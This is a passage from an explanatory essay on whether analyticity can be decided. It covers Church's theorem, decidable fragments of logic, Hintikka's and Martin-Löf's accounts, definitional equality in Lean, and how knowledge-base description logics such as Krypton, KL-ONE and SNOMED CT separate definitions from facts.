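If we define analyticity by axioms, some logical truths will not count as analytic, whichever axioms we pick. If we define it by interpretations, the status of some sentences will depend on questions about infinite sets. The Continuum Hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second-order sentence, made up only of logical words and variables, that is true under some interpretation if and only if the Continuum Hypothesis is false. The negation of that sentence is therefore a logical truth if and only if the hypothesis is true. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether the hypothesis is true, so they do not settle whether the negation is a logical truth. This example shows why Quine called second-order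 logic "set theory in sheep's clothing".

The logician Leon Henkin restored completeness by letting each interpretation specify which properties "every property" covers, possibly leaving some out. Any second-order sentence that is true in all such interpretations has a proof, so these truths are semi-decidable again. However, the sentence A no longer describes only the natural numbers.

### What can be decided, and at what cost

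We can get decidability back by restricting the language, as designers of knowledge bases usually do. The simplest restriction is to drop "all" and "some" along with the inner structure of sentences, which leaves propositional logic, where whole sentences are joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". The logician Emil Post showed that truth tables like Jack's can always decide what follows from what in this logic. With n different atomic sentences the table has 2ⁿ rows, so 10 sentences need 1,024 rows, 30 need about a billion, and 300 need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

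Programs often do much better than the table on the formulas people actually write, but nobody knows a method that is fast on all formulas. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. If a formula doesn't hold in every row, a single row in which it is false is enough to show this. Checking that row is quick, but finding it can be hard. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post, tens of thousands of other problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one, so if one has a fast solution, they all do. The P versus NP problem is whether such a solution exists, and it was still open when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on it on December 3, 2026.

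A richer decidable language has "all" and "some" but only one-place predicates, such as "bachelor" and "married", and no relations such as "warmer than". With two predicates there are four kinds of individual, since each predicate either applies or doesn't. Sentences in this language can't distinguish individuals of the same kind or count them. Their truth therefore depends only on which kinds have members, and we can list the possibilities.

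Take postulate (8) again. It leaves three kinds: bachelors, married people, and people who are neither, such as widows. At least one kind must have members, so there are seven possibilities. Now consider two sentences:

(13) If someone is married, then not everyone is a bachelor.

(14) If not everyone is a bachelor, then someone is married.

| Kinds that have members | Someone is married | Not everyone is a bachelor | (13) | (14) |
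|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelors | false | false | true | true |
| Married | true | true | true | true |
| Neither | false | true | true | false |
| Bachelors, married | true | true | true | true |
| Bachelors, neither | false | true | true | false |
| Married, neither | true | true | true | true |
| All three | true | true | true | true |

Sentence (13) is true in all seven rows, so it follows from (8) and is analytic. Sentence (14) is true in five rows and false in two, so neither it nor its negation follows from (8), and it is synthetic. The table covers interpretations of every size, including infinite ones, and the procedure always stops.

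The number of combinations to check also grows very quickly. With k predicates there are 2ᵏ kinds and, before any postulates are applied, 2^(2ᵏ) − 1 combinations, which is 255 for three predicates and over four billion for five. A careful program can skip most of them, but not always.

The two-variable fragment allows relations but only two variables, x and y. "Every pediatrician treats some child" fits: for every x, if x is a pediatrician, there is a y such that x treats y and y is a child. We can reuse a variable once we have finished with it, so "Everyone has a grandparent" fits too: for every x there is a y who is a parent of x, and there is an x who is a parent of that y. Carnap's second postulate for "warmer than" doesn't fit, because it compares three things at once.

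Erich Grädel, Phokion Kolaitis and Moshe Vardi showed in 1997 that if a two-variable sentence is true under some interpretation, it is true under one whose size is at most exponential in the length of the sentence. A program can therefore search for counterexamples up to that size and stop if it finds none. Such a search could not settle sentence (12) only because its postulates need a third variable. Decidability also ends at three variables because, as Bezhanishvili and Moss point out, three are enough to describe any Turing machine.

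Mathematicians have proved that no method is fast on the worst cases in either of these languages. Unlike the difficulty of propositional logic, this result does not depend on whether P equals NP.

### Undecidable is not the same as unclear

Every first-order sentence that follows from the postulates has a proof, and a Turing machine can eventually find it, so Church's theorem doesn't put any particular analytic sentence beyond proof. But we can't calculate in advance how long the search will take. If we could compute, from the length of a sentence, a limit on the length of its shortest proof (if it has one), we could search up to that limit and answer "no" if we found none. That would be a decision procedure, which Church's theorem rules out.

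Church and Turing ruled out a single method that always stops with the right answer for every sentence, but a program can still find proofs for many hard questions if we allow it to fail on others. In November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979, a simpler relative of P versus NP, and a computer checked both proofs.

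No fixed, trustworthy system of mathematics can prove all the "no" answers. If one could prove, for every sentence that doesn't follow from the postulates, that it doesn't follow, we could search for those proofs as well and decide every case, which is impossible. When one system can't prove that certain sentences are synthetic, another may be able to, but it will fail for others.

The class of analytic sentences is still exactly defined, even though it is undecidable. A machine either halts or doesn't, even if no one can find out which, so H either follows from its postulates or doesn't. Church and Turing could prove their theorem only because "follows from" has an exact definition. Quine's objection, that nothing singles out the rules of meaning, is a separate one. It would apply even to a class that a computer could recognize instantly, such as the sentences printed under the heading "Semantical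 Rules". If Church's result had gone the other way, a program could have determined everything that follows from "All ravens are black", but Quine would still have asked why that sentence counts as a rule of meaning.

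## Can analyticity be redefined so that it is always decidable?

Carnap counted every consequence of the meaning postulates as analytic, so no program can always tell which sentences are analytic. A narrower definition might let a program answer every time. It would also fit the idea that anyone who understands the words of an analytic sentence should be able to recognize that it is true.

### Comparing lists of marks

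Kant's notion of containment gives the simplest such definition if we take it literally. Suppose that a concept is a finite set of features, which logicians used to call its marks. "All A are B" is then analytic just in case every mark of B is also a mark of A. To check "All bachelors are men", a program needs two entries:

- bachelor: human, male, adult, unmarried
- man: human, male, adult

The program looks for each mark of "man" in the entry for "bachelor", finds all three and returns yes. For "All men are bachelors", it does not find "unmarried" in the entry for "man" and returns no. The lists are finite, so the program always stops, and it is fast even when the lists are long. If an entry contains a word that has its own entry, the program first replaces the word with its marks. This also ends unless the definitions are circular, as they are for "strice" and "grison".

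The method covers few sentences. It can't show that no bachelor is married, because the program treats "unmarried" as a label unconnected to "married". We can fix this by allowing negative marks such as "not married" and having the program check for clashes between entries. Definitions that use "or" are harder to handle. A weekend day is a Saturday or a Sunday, but a thing must have all the marks of a concept, so an entry with the marks "Saturday" and "Sunday" would describe a day that is both. We could add the mark "weekend day" to the entry for "Saturday", but that would record the answer instead of the definition. If marks can contain any combination of "not" and "or", comparing two concepts is as hard as propositional logic, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

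The program also has trouble with relations. Everyone who teaches a pediatrician teaches a doctor, and this seems to follow from what "pediatrician" means. But "teaches a pediatrician" is one mark and "teaches a doctor" is another, so the program finds no match. It would have to look inside the marks, as programs do with the languages built for comparing descriptions in knowledge bases.

Literal containment gives the same answer as Kant about bodies and extension, and it excludes (3), the sentence about bachelors and the blue moon, because (3) can't be expressed in its terms. But someone has to write the lists. Kant remarks late in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that one person may think of gold as something that doesn't rust, while another knows nothing of this. A program with the first person's list will classify "Gold does not rust" as analytic and a program with the second person's list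 won't, though neither has made an error.

### New individuals

Carl Hempel thought that all deduction resembles this comparison of lists. From "This figure is a right triangle" we can infer "This figure is a triangle", which repeats part of the first statement. Hempel held that the Pythagorean theorem, too, only repeats part of what the postulates of geometry state, even if we didn't know it. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, quote him as an example of the view that the logician Jaakko Hintikka attacked. Hintikka asked what the point of logic and mathematics would be if deduction never told us anything new.

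He distinguished two kinds of information. The depth information in a sentence depends on all the possibilities that the sentence excludes, as in Carnap's work with state-descriptions. Deduction never increases it, but no program can compute it in general, because first-order logic is undecidable. Surface information is computable, and deduction can increase it. The increase comes from steps that bring new individuals into the argument, and Hintikka regarded arguments with such steps as Kant's synthetic a priori. Here is a simple case:

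(15) If everyone has a parent, then everyone has a parent who has a parent.

1. Suppose that everyone has a parent, and take any person, Ann.
2. Ann has a parent. Call him Bob.
3. Bob also has a parent. Call her Carol.
4. So Ann has a parent who has a parent. Since Ann could be anyone, the same is true of everyone.

The supposition relates only two people at a time, a child and a parent, but the proof needs a third, Carol. By contrast, we can infer that Ann is a doctor from "All pediatricians are doctors" and "Ann is a pediatrician" without mentioning anyone else.

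If we limit how many individuals a proof may introduce, a program can try every possibility and stop. But no computable limit is high enough for every proof, because first-order logic would then be decidable, and it isn't.

Hintikka's distinction is real, but it doesn't match the one philosophers had drawn between truths by meaning and other truths. Sentence (15) is a logical truth, so Frege and Carnap would both call it analytic, and it is hard to see what anyone needs to know about it beyond the meanings of its words. D'Agostino and Floridi object that the account also counts too much as analytic. Propositional logic doesn't mention individuals, so Hintikka has to treat every valid inference in it as uninformative, including those whose truth tables have more rows than anyone could check.

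### Nested suppositions

D'Agostino and Floridi therefore draw a similar line within propositional logic. They call an inference analytic in a strict sense if we can get from the premises to the conclusion without supposing anything that the premises don't give us. They call such a supposition "virtual information". They compare it to creatures who live in a plane and would have to imagine lifting a triangle out of that plane to lay it on top of its mirror image.

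The permitted rules involve no suppositions. For example, we may infer B from "A or B" and "not A", or from "If A, then B" and A. The following inference uses only these two rules, so it has depth 0.

1. Jack is a bachelor or a widower. (premise)
2. Jack is not a widower. (premise)
3. If Jack is a bachelor, he is unmarried. (meaning postulate)
4. Jack is a bachelor. (from 1 and 2)
5. Jack is unmarried. (from 3 and 4)

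If we replace premise 2 with another postulate, "If Jack is a widower, he is unmarried", the conclusion still follows, but no depth-0 rule leads to it, because we don't know whether Jack is a bachelor. We have to consider both cases. If we suppose that he is a bachelor, he is unmarried by 3. If we suppose that he isn't, he is a widower by 1, so he is unmarried by the new postulate. He is unmarried either way, so we can drop the supposition. This inference has depth 1.

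The depth of an inference is the number of suppositions that we have to make one inside another, which *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) calls "nested iterations". An inference can use many suppositions side by side and still have depth 1. D'Agostino and Floridi show that a program can decide what follows at depth 0 in polynomial time. They state the same result for every other fixed depth but leave its proof to a later paper. If the premises and conclusion together contain n symbols, the time grows no faster than n² at depth 0, n⁴ at depth 1 and n⁶ at depth 2. For 1,000 symbols, n² is a million, n⁴ is a trillion and n⁶ is a million trillion. Every valid propositional inference has some depth, but no single depth covers them all.

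At depth 0 there are no logical truths. A proof of "Jack is married or he is not" has no premises to apply the rules to, so we can prove it only at depth 1, by supposing first that he is married and then that he isn't. D'Agostino and Floridi accept this result because people rarely use such sentences in ordinary reasoning. They also acknowledge that their rules give "or", "if" and "and" a weaker meaning than usual, based on the information a person has rather than on what is true. For example, we can be informed that Jack is a bachelor or a widower without being informed which he is.

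This redefinition seems to replace truth by meaning with a different notion. In the depth-1 inference, nearly everyone who understands "or" sees at once that Jack is unmarried, while some depth-0 derivations have thousands of steps, too many for anyone to take in at a glance. So depth doesn't measure how much an inference requires beyond understanding, though it is a good measure of one source of difficulty for a machine.

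The levels also depend on the design of the system. D'Agostino and Floridi say there are "several options" and describe an alternative in which a conclusion follows if adding its negation to the premises produces a contradiction by the depth-0 rules. Jack's depth-1 inference passes this test. If he isn't unmarried, the postulates imply that he is neither a bachelor nor a widower, which contradicts premise 1. D'Agostino and Floridi prefer their own version because, under the alternative, C can follow from B and B from A without C following from A. That is a sensible reason to choose a logic, but it doesn't show that the bachelor and widower inference depends on anything besides meaning.

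### Sentences with their proofs attached

Another proposal applies the word "analytic" to a sentence together with its proof. The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf explains the idea with a thermometer in *Аналитические и синтетические суждения в теории типов* (2011), the Russian text of a 1992 lecture that he published in English in 1994. If someone says that it is 25 degrees, analyzing the words won't show whether this is true. But if we take the sentence together with a thermometer that reads 25, anyone who still disagrees must have misunderstood the words. Martin-Löf calls the sentence by itself synthetic and the combination analytic. He thinks every synthetic judgment comes from an analytic one by leaving something out.

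In mathematics, what we leave out is the proof. Martin-Löf's type theory is a formal language in which every object has a type, and a proposition is the type of its own proofs. A proof is then an expression that a program can examine. "*c* is a proof of A" is an analytic judgment, while "A is true" means only that A has some proof, and is synthetic. His example is the logical law "If A, then if B, then A and B". We need two facts about proofs in type theory:

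- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "If A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

Let *c* be the function that takes a proof x of A and returns a function from any proof y of B to the pair (x, y). A program can check that *c* proves the law by working from the inside out. Since x proves A and y proves B, the pair proves "A and B". So the inner function proves "If B, then A and B", and *c* proves "If A, then if B, then A and B". The program never has to search. But someone who is told only that the law is true must find *c*, and for other propositions the search may never end.

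Martin-Löf concludes that the laws of logic, as logicians usually state them, are synthetic a priori. Frege had defined analytic truths as those provable from these laws and definitions. The two disagree partly about what to classify. Martin-Löf uses the familiar definition, on which a judgment is analytic if it is evident from the meanings of its terms, but he allows one of those terms to be a proof.

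This works well in mathematics, where the proof is itself a piece of language, but the thermometer example gives us reason to doubt that it works elsewhere. By the same reasoning, "All pediatricians are rich" seems to become analytic if we take it together with a complete set of pediatricians' bank statements. Then (1) and (2) no longer differ in the way that started the discussion. Martin-Löf grants that it would have been foreign to Kant to treat something outside language as part of a judgment.

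### Equal by definition

To check a proof, a program often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, which means roughly that they come to the same thing once we replace defined terms and carry out the computations. Type theorists call this definitional equality. According to Lean's reference manual, it is mechanically checkable in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, which is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Addition, for example, can have this definition:

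n + 0 = n

n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

Since 2 is 1 + 1, the second line turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1, which is 4. Frege found this step missing in Leibniz's proof, and the program takes it directly from the definition. It can confirm Kant's 7 + 5 = 12 in the same way, but not every simple law. In Lean, as *Elements of Differential Geometry in Lean* (2021) points out, n + 0 = n is true by definition, while 0 + n = n needs a proof. One line of the definition applies when the second number is 0 and the other when it is a successor, so neither applies when it is an unknown n. If we had defined addition by working through the first number, 0 + n = n would be true by definition and n + 0 = n would need the proof.

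In an early version of Martin-Löf's theory, a program can always decide definitional equality, as *An Implementation of Homotopy Type Theory in Isabelle/Pure* (2019) explains. Lean's theory has more powerful rules, and Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, shows that they make definitional equality undecidable. His argument uses the halting problem again. Choose a Turing machine M. For any number n, we can find out whether M runs for at least n steps by running it. Now define a function f:

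f(n) = f(n + 1) if M runs for at least n steps, and f(n) = 0 otherwise.

Whether f(0) equals 0 by definition depends on whether M halts. If M halts after 500 steps, applying the definition about 500 times gives 0. If M never halts, we go on to f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on without reaching 0. A program that could always tell whether f(0) equals 0 by definition could therefore decide whether any machine halts. Lean would normally reject f, because it requires a reason to think that a computation will end. Carneiro supplies one by working under a false assumption, roughly that nobody can count upward from 0 forever. Lean's rules have to apply under false assumptions too, because mathematicians use such assumptions in proofs by contradiction.

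Lean still works because its checker tests for a narrower relation. Any two expressions it accepts as equal are equal by definition, but it misses some pairs that are. It may confirm that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, yet fail to confirm that *a* equals *c* until the user writes in the middle step. One user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2019) calls such failures incredibly rare and reports never having met one. Carneiro also wrote a second checker, which stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of its main procedures. This limit was high enough for it to check all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics.

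So "true by definition in Lean" could refer either to the full relation in Lean's theory, which is undecidable, or to what the checker confirms, which is decidable. But what the checker confirms is a poor stand-in for sameness of meaning, because sameness of meaning is transitive and two expressions can't begin to mean the same because a programmer raised a limit from 1,000 to 2,000.

In *Analyticity and syntheticity in type theory revisited*, Bentzen (2023) objects more generally to tying analyticity to decidability. Martin-Löf explains the meaning of each kind of judgment informally, and several formal systems are faithful to his explanations. In some of them a program can always check whether an object has a given type, but in one that Martin-Löf published in 1982, no program can. To say that analytic judgments are decidable, we must first say which system has the "right" rules, and his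 explanations don't determine that. Bentzen proposes instead that a judgment is analytic when we can establish it just by computing the values of its expressions. For example, it is analytic that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, but synthetic that "add 2 to x" and "add x to 2" are the same function, because that depends on what happens for every number and no computation goes through them all. This definition stays closer to meaning, but it doesn't make analyticity always decidable, because some computations never end.

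Whichever relation we choose also depends on what Lean's users enter as definitions. Defining a word makes it equal by definition to the defining phrase, whereas an axiom only adds an assumption that later proofs can use. If a user defines "pediatrician" as "rich doctor who specializes in children", Lean will check a proof of "All pediatricians are rich" as easily as a proof of "All pediatricians are doctors". If another user leaves "pediatrician" undefined and enters both sentences as axioms, Lean will also treat them alike, as assumptions.

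## How do knowledge bases separate definitions from facts?

A Lean user has to decide whether to enter a sentence as a definition or as an axiom. The first programs for storing general knowledge didn't require this choice, and often nobody could tell whether a stored item was a definition or a fact. These programs draw conclusions from a knowledge base, which is a store of sentences in a formal language. In the early 1980s, a group of researchers divided the knowledge base into one part for definitions and another for facts. They did this for practical reasons, but it required them to draw the line that Quine said nobody had drawn.

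### Links with two readings

Early knowledge bases looked more like diagrams than lists of sentences. In the 1960s Ross Quillian recorded dictionary information as a semantic network, a set of concepts joined by links. Marvin Minsky later proposed frames, which describe a typical thing or situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots to fill in. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies* (Weida, 1991) reports that the two ideas had by then merged in common usage. Most of these systems arrange concepts in a hierarchy of "is-a" links, so that elephants have whatever properties the system records for animals. *Semantic Networks* (Sowa, 1987) traces such hierarchies back to the philosopher Porphyry, whose third-century tree defines humans by adding "rational" to a description of animals.

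Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, used an example to show that people were building networks without saying what their links meant. A node with one link to "telephone" and another to "black" might stand for the concept of a black telephone, or it might record that telephones are black. On the first reading, both links are part of a description, and nothing follows about any actual telephone. On the second, the link to "black" is used to make a false claim about telephones. Woods called links used to build a description structural and links used to make a claim assertional.

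Woods also compared "The dog that bit the man had rabies" with "The dog that had rabies bit the man". If a network has a single node for the dog, with one link to the biting and another to the rabies, both sentences produce the same diagram. He proposed adding a link from the node to a description of what it stands for. That description would include the biting for the first sentence and the rabies for the second. His distinction is wider than the one between analytic and synthetic sentences, because having bitten a man is not part of the meaning of "dog".

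Frames had the same ambiguity. A frame for "family" might list one male parent, one female parent and any number of children. Brachman, Fikes and Levesque, in *Krypton* (1983), point out that we can read this frame as a claim about all families or as an abbreviation for a longer description. If we read every frame as a claim, we can't simply form the description "a family with no children". We have to create a frame called "childless family" and state that its members have no children, as if this were an incidental fact about them, like having two working parents.

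Reading frames as descriptions avoids this problem but makes other inferences unsafe. For example, counting the nodes directly below "rock" doesn't show how many kinds of rock there are, because a user can add a description such as "large gray igneous rock" next to "igneous rock" at any time. In *What is-a is and isn't* (1983), Brachman catalogued the common readings of "is-a" links and suggested breaking the link into simpler parts, each with one meaning.

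Many frame systems also allowed exceptions, letting a user override an inherited property to describe, for instance, a three-legged elephant. In *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, Brachman (1985) argued that such overrides make it impossible to build descriptions whose meaning depends on their parts. If the frame for "bachelor" can cancel "unmarried", then learning that someone is a bachelor no longer guarantees anything about him, and no set of properties guarantees that he is a bachelor.

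### Krypton's two languages

Brachman, Fikes and Levesque's system Krypton has two languages. The language of the terminological part, or TBox, contains only the equivalents of noun phrases, such as "a person with at least three children". A noun phrase by itself is neither true nor false, so the TBox contains no claims. The language of the assertional part, or ABox, contains sentences. It has roughly the full power of first-order logic and takes its predicates from the TBox.

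Users can access the stored structures only through two kinds of operation, Tell and Ask. Each part has its own version of both.

| Part | Tell | Ask | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBox | By "bachelor" I mean "an unmarried person who is a man" | Does "unmarried person" subsume "bachelor"? Are "bachelor" and "wife" disjoint? | yes, no |
| ABox | Jack is a bachelor | Is Jack rich? | yes, no, unknown |

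One term subsumes another when everything the second describes must also fall under the first. Two terms are disjoint when nothing can fall under both. Brachman and his colleagues describe these as "analytical relationships", and the program works them out from the structure of the terms alone, with no help from the ABox. "A person with at least one child" subsumes "a person with at least three children" because of what the phrases mean. Their example of a sentence for the ABox is

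(16) Every person with at least three children owns a car.

Suppose we tell the ABox (16) and also that Ann has four children. If we then ask whether Ann owns a car, the answer is yes. But if we ask the TBox whether "car owner" subsumes "person with at least three children", the answer is no, whatever else we tell the ABox. Krypton would treat Quine's hearts and kidneys the same way. If we told the ABox that all and only creatures with a heart have a kidney, the TBox would still not treat the two descriptions as equivalent. Even a sentence of the form "Something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man" has no special status in the ABox.

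The ABox still depends on the TBox. If a user tells the system that Elsie is a cow, it should conclude from the definition of "cow" that Elsie is an animal and not a bull. The simplest way to allow this would be to copy each definition into the ABox as a sentence, which is Carnap's method of meaning postulates. In *KRYPTON*, a second paper from the same year, Brachman, Fikes and Levesque reject this method because it stores the same information twice and makes a definition look like any other fact with the same logical form.

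Instead, they changed the ABox's inference rules. An ordinary theorem prover looks for a sentence and its negation, such as "Elsie is a cow" and "Elsie is not a cow". Krypton's prover would also treat "This is a triangle" and "This is a rectangle" as contradictory, because triangles and rectangles are disjoint in the TBox. Some pairs conflict only under a condition, which the prover has to keep track of. If a rectangle is a polygon whose angles are all right angles, then "This is a polygon" and "This is not a rectangle" conflict only when all the polygon's angles are right angles.

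The ABox needs this general kind of reasoning because people often have incomplete information. If Smith owns only cows and one of his animals has escaped into the field, then there is a cow in the field, although we don't know which one. A program that only searched a frame system for an entry describing that cow would find nothing.

Unlike Carnap's inductive logic, Krypton records whether a sentence was adopted as a rule of meaning or accepted as a fact, because the user has to choose between a Tell operation for definitions and one for facts. Like Lean, it can't check whether the choice is right. If a user puts "rich" into the definition of "pediatrician", then "rich person" subsumes "pediatrician", whatever the ABox holds about pediatricians' finances.

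### Showing that a married bachelor is impossible

Modern systems answer subsumption questions by a method that resembles Kant's test of contradiction. They use description logics, a family of logics that grew out of Brachman's earlier system KL-ONE, and most of them are decidable fragments of first-order logic. People use them to write ontologies, formal vocabularies for a domain with axioms that relate the terms. In 1991 Manfred Schmidt-Schauß and Gert Smolka published a method for one of these logics that tries to construct a counterexample and reports a subsumption if every attempt fails. Take these definitions:

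- man: an adult male person
- bachelor: a man who has no spouse
- unmarried person: a person who has no spouse

To find out whether "unmarried person" subsumes "bachelor", the program proceeds as follows.

1. Suppose that someone, call him Jack, is a bachelor but not an unmarried person.
2. Replace "bachelor" with its definition. Jack is a man and has no spouse.
3. Replace "man" with its definition. Jack is an adult, a male and a person.
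4. Replace "unmarried person" in the same way. Since Jack is not a person who has no spouse, either he is not a person or he has a spouse.
5. Try the first alternative. Jack is not a person, which contradicts step 3.
6. Try the second alternative. Jack has a spouse, call her Ann. But by step 2 he has none, which is a contradiction.
7. No alternatives remain, so the answer is yes: every bachelor is unmarried.

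The program also detects when a subsumption fails. To test whether "bachelor" subsumes "unmarried person", it assumes that Jill is an unmarried person but not a bachelor. Then she is a person without a spouse, and either she is not a man or she has a spouse. The second alternative is contradictory, but the first is possible because nothing requires her to be male. The program has described an unmarried person who is not a bachelor, so "bachelor" does not subsume "unmarried person".

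With definitions like these, the procedure always stops, because each step replaces a description with shorter ones and the definitions aren't circular. As with Kant's test, the contradiction appears only because someone has already defined "bachelor".

### The price of a richer language

Krypton's ABox queries the TBox between the steps of a deduction, so the TBox has to respond quickly. Brachman and his colleagues note that if answering these queries were as hard as general theorem proving, they might as well have used meaning postulates. Church's and Turing's results imply that no algorithm could decide every subsumption if users could define terms with any formula of first-order logic. Brachman's group therefore limited the TBox to a few ways of combining terms, chosen to cover what people usually put in frames.

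Small additions to such a language can be costly. One of Krypton's operators narrows a relation, forming "son" from "child" and "man". Brachman and colleagues estimated that without this operator the time for a subsumption question grows with the square of the length of the descriptions, whereas with it the problem is as hard as theorem proving in propositional logic. The next year Levesque and Brachman proved that adding such an operator to a small language of this kind turns an easy problem into a hard one. An example suggests why:

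(17) a person whose car-owning children are all doctors and whose carless children are all doctors

(18) a person whose children are all doctors

Everyone who fits (17) also fits (18), but showing this takes both halves of (17). The program has to take an arbitrary child and consider both the case where the child owns a car and the case where the child doesn't. D'Agostino and Floridi would say that this inference has depth 1, because it requires a supposition that the premises don't contain. Ten independent properties like car ownership can produce 1,024 cases. Without the operator, a description can only restrict all of a person's children at once, and a program can compare two descriptions part by part, as it compares lists of marks.

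Levesque and Brachman concluded that a general-purpose system should leave out anything that makes correct classification slow in the worst case. Classification places each term in the hierarchy by working out which terms subsume it. Doyle and Patil (1991) summarize the reasons for this conclusion in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*. Someone may use the system where a late answer could be fatal, so a good average time isn't enough. If the classifier misses some subsumptions, a definition may have a different meaning in the system than the user intended.

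NIKL, a successor of KL-ONE, shows how this can happen. Its users could state that the emotional states "happy" and "unhappy" exclude each other and cover all the possibilities, but the classifier ignored such statements. If a user had defined "unhappy" only in this way, the classifier merged it with "emotional state" into one concept, treating the two terms as synonyms.

In 1989 Schmidt-Schauß proved that subsumption in KL-ONE is undecidable, so no algorithm can always classify KL-ONE descriptions completely. Peter Patel-Schneider proved that subsumption in NIKL is undecidable too. The undecidability comes from descriptions that compare two chains of relations, such as "a person whose children's friends are all friends of hers". The proof for KL-ONE needs only a core fragment with no "or" and no unrestricted "not", so even a language with few constructs can be undecidable.

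Doyle and Patil thought designers had left too much out of the restricted languages. In the United States, for example, a legally employable person is someone of working age who is either a citizen or a legal immigrant, but these languages had no "or" to express that. A user who couldn't express a definition had to enter the term as a primitive, which has no sufficient conditions, so a program couldn't discover that anything fell under it unless a user had said so. When one group rewrote ABEL, a program that diagnoses disorders of the body's salts and acids, in NIKL, it found that fewer than a third of the concepts could be classified. NIKL was limited mainly because some poorly defined parts of KL-ONE had been removed, not because its designers wanted to make classification fast. Doyle and Patil still took the result as evidence that restricting a language to make classification faster helps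 with only a small fraction of the concepts.

Doyle and Patil also doubted that the worst case was the right measure. NIKL's classifier could take exponential time, but it usually responded quickly because so many terms were primitives. They added that a query normally goes to the whole system, including the ABox, where reasoning may never end, so a fast TBox can't guarantee a prompt answer, though a user can stop the program if it takes too long.

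Since then, logicians have found useful languages at both ends of the scale. The EL family allows "and" and descriptions of the form "has some such-and-such", but not "or" or "not". Franz Baader, Sebastian Brandt and Carsten Lutz showed in 2005 that subsumption stays polynomial in an extended version of EL, even when users add general axioms. At the other end, SROIQ, the logic behind the web ontology language OWL 2, has "or", "not", counting and limited chains of relations, and is still decidable. Yevgeny Kazakov proved in 2008 that its worst cases take at least doubly exponential time. When n is only 10, 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits.

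| Language | Worst case for subsumption |
|---|---|
| Small frame language, without terms like "son" | grows with the square of the length |
| The same language with such terms | at least as hard as propositional logic |
| KL-ONE | undecidable |
| EL family | polynomial |
| SROIQ | decidable, but at least doubly exponential |

The contrast matters for SNOMED CT, a terminology for medical records with more than 350,000 concepts, whose definitions mostly fit within the EL family. Here is a simplified example in its style:

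- appendicitis: a disease located in some appendix
- intestinal disease: a disease located in some intestinal structure
- Every appendix is an intestinal structure.

The program starts from the definition of appendicitis. The disease is located in an intestinal structure, which is enough to make it an intestinal disease, so the program adds "Appendicitis is an intestinal disease" to the hierarchy, although nobody entered that sentence. Because EL has no "or" or "not", the program never has to check alternatives. It adds consequences until it finds no more, and their number can't exceed a fixed power of the number of terms.

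ELK, a reasoner that Kazakov, Markus Krötzsch and František Simančík introduced in 2011, classifies the whole of SNOMED CT this way in seconds on an ordinary computer. Reasoners for the full OWL 2 language, such as HermiT and Pellet, also handle many real ontologies well, because authors seldom combine its features in the ways that cause the worst cases. But these reasoners aren't guaranteed to be fast, and they still fail on some ontologies.

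### Facts enter the TBox

Doyle and Patil's second objection concerns the separation of definitions from facts. Their title echoes Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", and one of the two theses they attack is that a system should classify terms by their definitions alone. They say this thesis parallels the analytic/synthetic distinction.

We can easily define "treatable disease" as a disease for which there is a treatment. Acute glomerulonephritis, a kidney disease, is treatable. But having a treatment isn't part of the meaning of "acute glomerulonephritis", so that fact belongs in the ABox, and a classifier that ignores the ABox won't list the disease as treatable. Doctors would probably find a list that included such diseases more useful than one based on definitions alone. The same problem affects "solvable problem", "illegal act" and "industrial nation".

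A user could get the desired result by adding "treatable" to the definition of the disease, but this would record a medical discovery as a matter of meaning. Doyle and Patil mention that quinine made malaria a treatable disease. If we recorded that discovery this way, the word "malaria" would have changed its meaning when people found out about quinine. Grice and Strawson distinguish changing a word's meaning from changing one's mind, and the discovery would wrongly count as a change of meaning simply because the classifier looks only at definitions.

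Designers of description logics solved this problem by allowing general axioms in the TBox. Sentence (16), which Krypton's users had to put into the ABox, becomes a TBox axiom saying that "car owner" subsumes "person with at least three children". The program then uses it in classification. To find out whether "car owner" subsumes "person with four children", it can reason in this way:

1. Suppose that Ann is a person with four children but not a car owner.
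2. Someone with four children has at least three.
3. By (16), Ann is a car owner, which contradicts step 1.
4. So every person with four children is a car owner.

This has the same form as the proof that bachelors are unmarried, and the program reports both results as subsumptions. In a modern description logic, the TBox contains general statements about terms, and the ABox contains statements about named individuals, such as "Jack is a bachelor" or "Ann is Jack's sister". Putting a sentence in the TBox therefore no longer implies that anyone considers it true by definition.

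OWL lets an author state that two terms are equivalent, and authors commonly use this to write definitions. But an author can also use it to state that all and only creatures with a heart have a kidney. The program will then treat the two descriptions as interchangeable in every question about subsumption, as they are in Quine's extensional language. SNOMED CT distinguishes terms whose stated conditions are sufficient from terms whose conditions are only necessary. A program can apply the first kind of term automatically, but a condition may be sufficient only as a matter of fact. If all and only the patients with a certain gene develop a disease, having the gene is a sufficient condition for the disease, whatever the disease's name means.

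Doyle and Patil were right that a classifier should use facts. Krypton's separate question about meaning was also useful, and a system could keep both. Hofmeister's *Intensional Subsumption in a General Taxonomic Knowledge Representation Language* (1994) develops a proposal by Woods in which users label definitions and facts differently but the classifier can use both. If an OWL author labeled the definitions, a program could classify once with all the axioms and again with only the labeled ones. Only the first run would list (16) as a subsumption, but the program would still depend on the author's labels to tell definitions from facts.

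Hofmeister, citing the theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, also suggests that we could view definitions as the beliefs a person would give up last. But people hold some plain facts as firmly as any definition, as we saw with Ann's ravens.

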